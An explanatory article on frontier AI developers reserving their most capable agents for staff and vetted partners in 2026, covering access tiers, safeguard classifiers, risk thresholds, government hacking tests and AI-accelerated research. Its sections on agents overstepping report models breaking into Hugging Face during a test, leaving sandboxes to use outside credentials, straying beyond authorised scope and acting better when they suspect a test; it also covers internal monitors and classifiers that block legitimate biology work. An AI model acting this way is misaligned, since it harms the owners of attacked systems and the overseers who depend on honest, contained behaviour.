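# Reserving the most capable AI agents for internal use and vetted partners

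## What does it mean to reserve an AI agent, and how did the practice begin?

In 2026 the companies building the most capable AI systems began to withhold some of them from the public, or to sell the public a more restricted version than the one their own staff and chosen partners used. The best-known early case is Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In the *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, Anthropic called it the most capable model it had trained and gave the jump in capability as its reason for not making it generally available. It instead offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's web page for the scheme, *Claude Project Glasswing*, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and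 the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 further organisations.

These partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use the model (a token is a word or part of one), though Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for them. A bank or software firm outside the group could not buy access.

Mythos Preview matters mostly for the agents that people can build on it. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a code runner or a browser, with little human direction. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attacks on them without a person guiding each step. The model decides what to do next, and ordinary software runs the commands and returns the results. A company that withholds a model also prevents outsiders from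 building agents on it, so reserving an agent nearly always means reserving a model.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are *frontier developers*, companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A frontier developer runs a two-tier arrangement when it gives a few users a stronger or less restricted system than everyone else gets. The *restricted tier* consists of the developer's own staff and the outside organisations it invites or admits after checking who they are. The *public tier* is everyone else, including ordinary paying customers.

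Developers mostly distinguish the tiers by access to *dual-use* capabilities, which are useful for both attack and defence. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might type it before repairing a product, and a thief might type it after stealing one, so the wording of the request often isn't enough to tell them apart.

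For the public tier, developers handle this with a *safeguard classifier*, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks or diverts those it rates as dangerous. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, describes one that monitored GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, for suspicious activity and sent risky traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2. Developers also train the main model itself to refuse clearly malicious requests. A company can switch off a classifier for a single customer, but changing what the model itself refuses usually takes more training and produces a second version of the model.

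### Four forms of reservation

**Internal use only.** The developer uses the model for its own work, a practice known as *internal deployment*, and offers it to nobody else. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which relays reporting by Axios, an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. The article also says the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far ahead of the public ones, but this comes from unnamed people familiar with the companies, and outsiders can do little to check it. Nearly every model goes through this stage. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

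Mythos Preview moved to invited-partner access in April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the first group at about 40 organisations, while Anthropic later said roughly 50, which fits its eleven launch partners plus the "over 40" others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) records that the company added approximately 150 more in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare, across more than 15 countries. This made the group about four times as large in two months, though nearly everyone was still excluded.

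On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for its existing Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model and cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In Fable 5, classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

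How much the public tier loses under this form depends almost entirely on the task. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any such switch, and Anthropic rated the two versions as effectively equal for those sessions. In its tests of offensive hacking, run in a mode that blocked answers outright, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. A novelist or an accountant would therefore hardly notice the difference, but a security tester would lose the ability the model is famous for. The restrictions can also vary by profession. For example, Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers Fable 5 with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on.

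The pairing has continued. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, dates the public release of Fable 5.1 to 1 September and describes its twin, Mythos 5.1, as open only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair in November, with the same split. The safeguards change between releases. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of about 55% fewer blocked requests in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, and both claims rest on its own testing.

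OpenAI builds its less guarded versions differently. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained further for security work so that it refuses less and can also take apart compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of its successor two weeks after the company released the general model, GPT-5.5, to the public.

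**Public release after a period of selected use.** On 26 June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest general model, to a small group of *trusted partners*. Since that month, US policy has used the term for organisations with early access to a frontier model with the government's knowledge or approval. OpenAI planned to open the model to everyone "in the coming weeks". In such cases the public is meant to get the same product later, but nobody can know during the delay whether it will. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also delaying the release of a stronger model, Astra, after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

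AI companies deliberately let some customers benefit from restricted access they do not hold themselves. In June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), OpenAI let approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 with reduced restrictions inside the products they sell. Similarly, Anthropic lets large business customers have Mythos 5.2 search their code through Claude Security, a code-scanning product, without being approved to use the model directly. They get a list of flaws, which is much less than a general-purpose hacking agent. The restricted tier also has levels within it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes two in OpenAI's Daybreak program, Blue for defensive work and Red for more advanced tasks, some of them offensive.

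### From GPT-2 to structured access

The practice of holding models back predates AI agents. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any opening passage in plausible English, but published only a small version because it worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. It then published larger versions in steps. In November 2019 it released the full model of 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

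Gizmodo pointed out in its coverage of Mythos that three of Anthropic's later founders, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, worked at OpenAI when it delayed GPT-2. But the blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI delayed GPT-2 out of general precaution, without knowing what the effects would be, whereas Anthropic was responding to a specific, demonstrated danger. This seems right. The same post calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that its maker did not at first release to the public at all, which overlooks GPT-3.

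OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 but never published its parameters. It ran the model on its own computers and let approved applicants send text to it through an interface, with a waiting list until late 2021. OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for this: the interface brought in revenue, few outsiders had machines large enough to run the model, and the company could cut off a user who misused it. OpenAI could not do that with GPT-2, which it had released in stages, because it had no way to take the model back once people had downloaded it.

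In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance at Oxford, named the approach and set out a theory of it in a paper called *Structured Access*. Under structured access, a developer keeps control of an AI system but lets people use it, restricts what they can do with it, and prevents them from getting round the restrictions by altering or copying the model. Most commercial AI services have worked roughly like this since.

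The programs of 2026 keep the interface but vary the terms of access by user. OpenAI said in its April announcement that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. Companies usually vary the terms through a *trusted-access program*, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. The main steps in 2026 were as follows.

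| Date (2026) | Model or program | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex | Users who passed identity checks; more permissive models by invitation | OpenAI |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Roughly 50 partner organisations | Anthropic |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | OpenAI |
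| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Limited preview | OpenAI |
| 2 June | Expansion of Project Glasswing | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5, twin of the public Fable 5 | Existing Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 22 June | Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, with GPT-5.5 | Security vendors, for use in their own products | Axios |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol, before its public release | Small group of trusted partners | OpenAI |
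| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vetted defenders | Axios |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1, twin of the public Fable 5.1 | Vetted organisations | mythos.one |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2, twin of the public Fable 5.2 | Organisations approved for security or biomedical work | Anthropic |

### Withholding a model and prohibiting a capability

Each entry in that table is a company's decision about who may use its own product. Such a decision binds only the company's customers, and the company can reverse it at any time. Anthropic noted in the system card that even its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, did not require it to hold Mythos Preview back. A prohibition, by contrast, would forbid anyone to build, sell or use a system that could do what Mythos Preview does, and some authority would have to enforce it against companies that disagreed.

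The closest thing to a prohibition in 2026 was a US government directive in June. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic took both offline to comply. The directive was legally binding, but it covered only two models from one company and left other developers free to work on equally strong ones.

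The developers expected others to catch up. When OpenAI started its pilot in February, it predicted that many providers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, some of them *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run them and the developer cannot withdraw access. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards. Both companies sell security tools and have an interest in the forecast, so it should be discounted somewhat, but there was some evidence for it at the time. On the day of the Mythos announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* and remarked that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for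 finding vulnerabilities. One week later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber and plans to extend its access program to thousands of individual defenders.

Measurements of how close the rivals came are poor. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 on a hacking benchmark called CyScenarioBench, but each company's score comes from a different set of tasks. Comparisons between Anthropic's own models are more reliable. On a test of 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had already published, the reserved Mythos 5.1 rediscovered 78.3%, while Opus 5.5, part of the company's ordinary product line, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Only those safeguards kept that skill from Anthropic's ordinary customers.

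Withholding can give the restricted tier a *head start*, the time between its first use of a capability and the day the capability becomes generally available. Anthropic's staff had the Mythos class's general abilities from 24 February and its partners had them from 7 April. The public got Fable 5 on 9 June, so the head start was fifteen weeks for staff and nine for partners. For hacking, the head start did not end in June, because Fable 5's classifiers block that work. It ends when Anthropic relaxes the classifiers or when someone else puts a comparable model on the open market, and Anthropic controls only the first of these.

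## Why do developers say they hold their strongest agents back?

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back and went nine weeks without public sales of its best model, although it expected rivals to catch up within a year. Developers give two main reasons for restrictions like this. A customer might use the agent to attack somebody, or the agent might do damage that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats these as separate routes to severe harm. Vetting customers helps against misuse but does very little about an agent that oversteps its instructions, since that can happen with an honest customer or on the developer's own computers.

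Critics suspect that developers also have commercial motives: they are short of computing capacity, they fear that rivals will copy their models, and they gain publicity from calling a model too dangerous to sell.

### Misuse, and the thresholds for it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts models by what they could do in the wrong hands. It sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It counts only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so ordinary password theft does not qualify.

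In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model reaches Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

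For a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Neither level requires OpenAI to reserve a model for selected customers. If the safeguards are good enough, it can release a High model to everyone. Two-tier access is one way to meet the requirement while still selling the dangerous capability to some customers.

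GPT-5.3-Codex, launched in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this threshold but applied the safeguards because it could not rule it out. In tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, the model did well on narrow, clearly defined tasks but completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which require an attack from beginning to end. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* therefore calls the High designation "a conservative deployment posture".

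OpenAI's restricted tier for hacking skills, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a precaution. It launched alongside the model, and people who did security work could apply to join. OpenAI expected its new monitoring to affect a very small portion of traffic.

There was much more evidence for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met that level, the first of its models to do so. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In sessions led by experts, Astra also used previously unreported flaws to break through the protections of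 a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced security work first, and later extend it to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version of Astra with stronger safeguards. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules), it refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher-risk.

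Ordinary users may notice the safeguards this time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the flagged action, but in software connected directly to the model, the task stops.

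It isn't clear how strongly the evidence supports placing Astra above the Critical threshold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model consistently exploited serious flaws across a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI's experts reported success against targets they described as hardened. Both findings can be true, because the testers used different targets and "hardened", a term the Critical threshold depends on, has no fixed meaning.

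OpenAI also decides for itself when a model has crossed a threshold and what to do about it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In Astra's case, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after a security incident in July, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this satisfies the 2025 promise to halt depends partly on when Astra became Critical, a date OpenAI set itself.

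Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. OpenAI divides its biology thresholds similarly. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, and Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or completes the engineering without human help.

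Anthropic's biology restrictions thus do not depend on a finding that its models can help to invent a weapon, and they cover far more than weapons work. Help Net Security reports that the classifiers in Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks, and that organisations can apply for the unblocked version through a Life Sciences Verification Program. The restrictions mostly affect legitimate biologists, because they send most of the requests.

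### What government testers measured

Two government bodies have tested the restricted models themselves. One, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, which Anthropic supplied later, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

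The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency, ran ExploitBench on several models. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built this test from 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets an unrepaired copy of V8 along with the repair, and must write the most powerful attack it can. A model's score is the average share of 16 milestones it reaches per flaw. The scores in the last column below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), except the one for Kimi K3.

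| Model | Access | Completed the 32-step attack | Average steps | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Invited partners | 3 of 10; newer version 6 of 10 | 22 (first version) | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Public, with safeguards | 3 of 10 | – | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Public, with safeguards | – | – | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Public, with safeguards | 0 of 10 | 16 | – |
| Kimi K3 (China) | Public, open-weight | 1 of 10 | 17 | 32 (separate run) |
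| GLM-5.2 (China) | Public, open-weight | – | 11 | 21.4 |

The Kimi K3 figures and GLM-5.2's average steps come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 24 on ExploitBench in that assessment, so small differences between runs mean little.

Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at writing attacks, but it did not lead on every hacking test. On the 285 puzzles in CAISI's other hacking test, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. The news site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 also scored higher on AISI's expert-level puzzles, with 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, though that gap was within the margin of error. OpenAI had already put GPT-5.5 on general sale with safeguards.

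AISI's network was easier to attack than a well-run company's. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also built in a route to full control and given the model initial access. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find flaws, because the model starts from one that somebody else has found.

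AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit, so an attacker with more money might get further. The testers also switched off the companies' safeguard classifiers for the American closed models. This is the right way to measure what a restricted version can do, but the results are weak evidence of what a member of the public could get from the version with safeguards.

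By August, four publicly released closed models had completed AISI's network attack, one of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 also completed it, though it was far weaker than the best American models, which averaged 28.5 steps. Its completion matters because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack and its developer cannot recall the model.

I think these results support guarding the capability more than withholding a whole model. Anthropic had moved to a guarded public version by June.

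### When the agent itself oversteps

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No malicious customer was involved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and the early results from Astra as the reasons for more urgent work on monitoring and containment.

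OpenAI then built a test around the incident, giving models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to its instructions and limits. On 9 September it added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

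The caution soon looked justified when Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A good result for one version evidently doesn't carry over to its successor.

Anthropic's figures moved in the opposite direction. The company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed test environment), and a model could solve most of them only by going outside it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the models, so these rates do not measure how often the models do this in ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 and its public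 counterpart were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and part of the improvement may come from the models behaving better when they suspect a test.

These numbers do not explain why Anthropic reserves Mythos in particular. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, both ordinary products, went outside the sandbox in 3.3% and 5.1% of scenarios. In June, when Mythos 5 had the worst rate of the group, Anthropic was selling the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5. According to The Decoder, the reserved model Mythos Preview broke the rules of AISI's hacking tests in 7.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the five models tested, while GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1%.

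An agent's misbehavior is a good reason to delay it for everyone, including the developer's own staff, but a rather weak reason to give it only to selected firms. A developer could argue that a few expert customers would notice misbehavior sooner than millions of ordinary ones, but those experts run the agent with fewer safeguards, often on software that many other people depend on.

### Computing capacity, copying and publicity

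A developer short of computing capacity has to limit the use of an expensive model somehow, and safety is a more flattering reason to give than a shortage. Prices are consistent with this explanation for the spring of 2026. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost. The 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one attempt would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 with Mythos Preview and between $800 and $4,000 with Mythos 5.2. Price is only a rough guide to the cost of running a model, because a company can also charge more when it has no competition.

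A shortage of computing capacity explains much less after June. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model and a standard price, so Anthropic saves no obvious capacity by selling a customer Fable instead of Mythos. Even in April, a company that was only rationing capacity would have had little reason to give its partners free credits. Anthropic's records of its computer usage in April and May would help settle the question, as would evidence of whether it added partners when new machines arrived or when the partners met its security requirements.

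Protection against copying is harder to separate from safety. Anthropic says that distillation happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards. If so, a copied Mythos would be both a commercial loss and a hacking tool that nobody controls. Keeping the model from the public limits the answers copiers can collect. But Anthropic says its other defences cut the data copiers obtained by 90% to 99%, and it uses them on the public Fable 5.2.

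The choice of partners also counts against fear of copying as the main motive. The first Glasswing group included Google, which trains its own frontier models. A contract with a known company gives Anthropic some protection that it lacks against anonymous accounts, but a developer worried mainly about rivals would be unlikely to choose one as an early partner. Anthropic also sells its best coding and mathematics abilities to everyone, and it would probably reserve those too if copying were its main concern, since rivals want them as well.

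While training the 5.2 models, Anthropic limited their gains in some skills useful for building AI, such as improving the design of language models. This decision is more ambiguous because it might slow a dangerous acceleration of AI research, but it also denies competitors a useful assistant. It would help to know whether Anthropic's own researchers use a version without this limit.

The charge that developers hold agents back for publicity is the easiest to test, at least in part, because outsiders can check whether the claims were exaggerated. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI attributed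 some of the scepticism to several early comparisons that had mistakenly used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview is a leap forward holds up well for writing attacks but is unproven for finding flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that firms with early access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, but Epoch AI warns that such a rise could come partly from the money spent on searching.

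A claim can be both true and good publicity, so its accuracy alone doesn't reveal a developer's motive. Decisions that work against a company's commercial interests are better evidence. OpenAI gained no customers by pausing training or by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's 39% for Mythos 5 makes poor marketing. The motive for restricting hacking skills is harder to judge, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell security products and profit from a reputation for having the strongest tools. Once open-weight models match Mythos Preview, withholding that level of skill would do little to stop attackers, so a company that kept doing it would need another reason.

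## What do developers do with agents that nobody outside can use?

When a developer keeps an agent from its customers, its own staff usually continue to use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines this internal deployment at length. Companies had published very little about the practice at the time, so the report mostly covers what they could do. Anthropic and OpenAI published some figures on it in 2026.

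An internal agent may have fewer safeguards than a product. Developers can use a model before adding the refusals and classifiers that customers encounter, and researchers also use "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards often make a model less useful, so staff have some reason to want them weaker. A company also has less reason to refine a system that no customer will see.

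Permissions can differ even more. An internal agent may be able to read the company's code and research results, start experiments on its computers and change the software that trains the next model. Stix and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the agent could alter its own *weights* (parameters) or the software that monitors it. Outsiders don't know how much of this any company allows.

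Anthropic has described its monitoring. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a monitor on the company's main internal platform screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a human. These numbers don't measure how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or what both systems missed.

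Any business can use agents to write software or answer email. A frontier developer can also use them to build the agents' own successor.

### From a stronger agent to a stronger successor

When a company finishes training a model, it gives its researchers an agent built on it. The researchers use the agent for tasks such as writing code, repairing failed training runs and analysing results. If the agent does these faster than they could, they can test more ideas in a month. The company combines the ideas that work in the next training run, which produces a better model than it would otherwise have had by that date. The researchers then switch to an agent built on the new model and give it harder work. The extreme form of this process is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

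Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible gain with algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing a developer needs to reach a given performance. They start from an estimate that efficiency improves threefold each year. If agents raised that to ninefold, the company would make what had been a year's progress at the earlier rate in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3.

This alone gives the company a higher but constant speed. Runaway progress would require each successor to raise the speed again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

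The work that people still do can hold up the loop. By Amdahl's law, if agents do a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If agents do 80% of the work, even infinitely fast agents make the process only five times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. A later study of Anthropic's workforce found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. One engineer in the study, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

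Computing power is another possible limit, because researchers with fast agents can design experiments more quickly than the available chips can run them. Ideas may also get harder to find. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considered a future in which its growth curves flatten or energy and chips run short, but thought it unlikely because it had seen no flattening so far.

A company can also stop the loop on purpose, but this is difficult because researchers can move their work to other models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing researchers used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, when the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of its possible hacking skills. Their use of other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

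### What the developers report, and what the figures count

Anthropic publishes the most quoted figure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The figure is based on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put the AL4 share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, with more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March, so the rise took about half a year by either account.

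A person still supervises the work Claude leads. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings, so any tendency Claude has to overrate its own contribution would raise the result. The index also measures Claude's share of the work rather than its share of the progress, and a few human decisions about what to try may matter more to progress than all the code.

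Counts of agents are even weaker evidence. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main platform at any one time. By then, agents that employees directed themselves were working six times as many hours as the employees. If those hours include waiting, which took up around 80% of session time, the agents' active work was only about 1.2 times the human hours.

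OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person several days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

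OpenAI's other data suggest that the intern is fairly dependent on people. A human had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its usage figures.

Code output is the easiest thing to measure and perhaps the easiest to misread. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in code output. In a July note, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked out what such a rise would mean for researchers. If code is useful only alongside other work, such as choosing experiments, researchers who code faster spend more of their time on that other work. To produce eight times as much code, they must then code at least 23 times faster, yet their overall productivity rises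 only 2.75-fold. If more code can replace most other work, researchers spend almost all their time coding. This nearly doubles their coding hours, so they need to write only 4.2 times as much code per hour.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its overall research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The system card for Haiku 5.5 raised the estimate to 1.7 times.

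The best outside check came in November, after METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speedup since October 2025 was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

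The finding doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's August statement, because the company compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with the pace before October 2025. If AI assistance accounted for 80% of a doubling in pace, AI alone made research about 1.8 times as fast, and the difference between that and twice as fast is well within the uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

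The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 once other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's caution that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. In informal polls, employees using the strongest internal model estimated their own speedup at around 12 times, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

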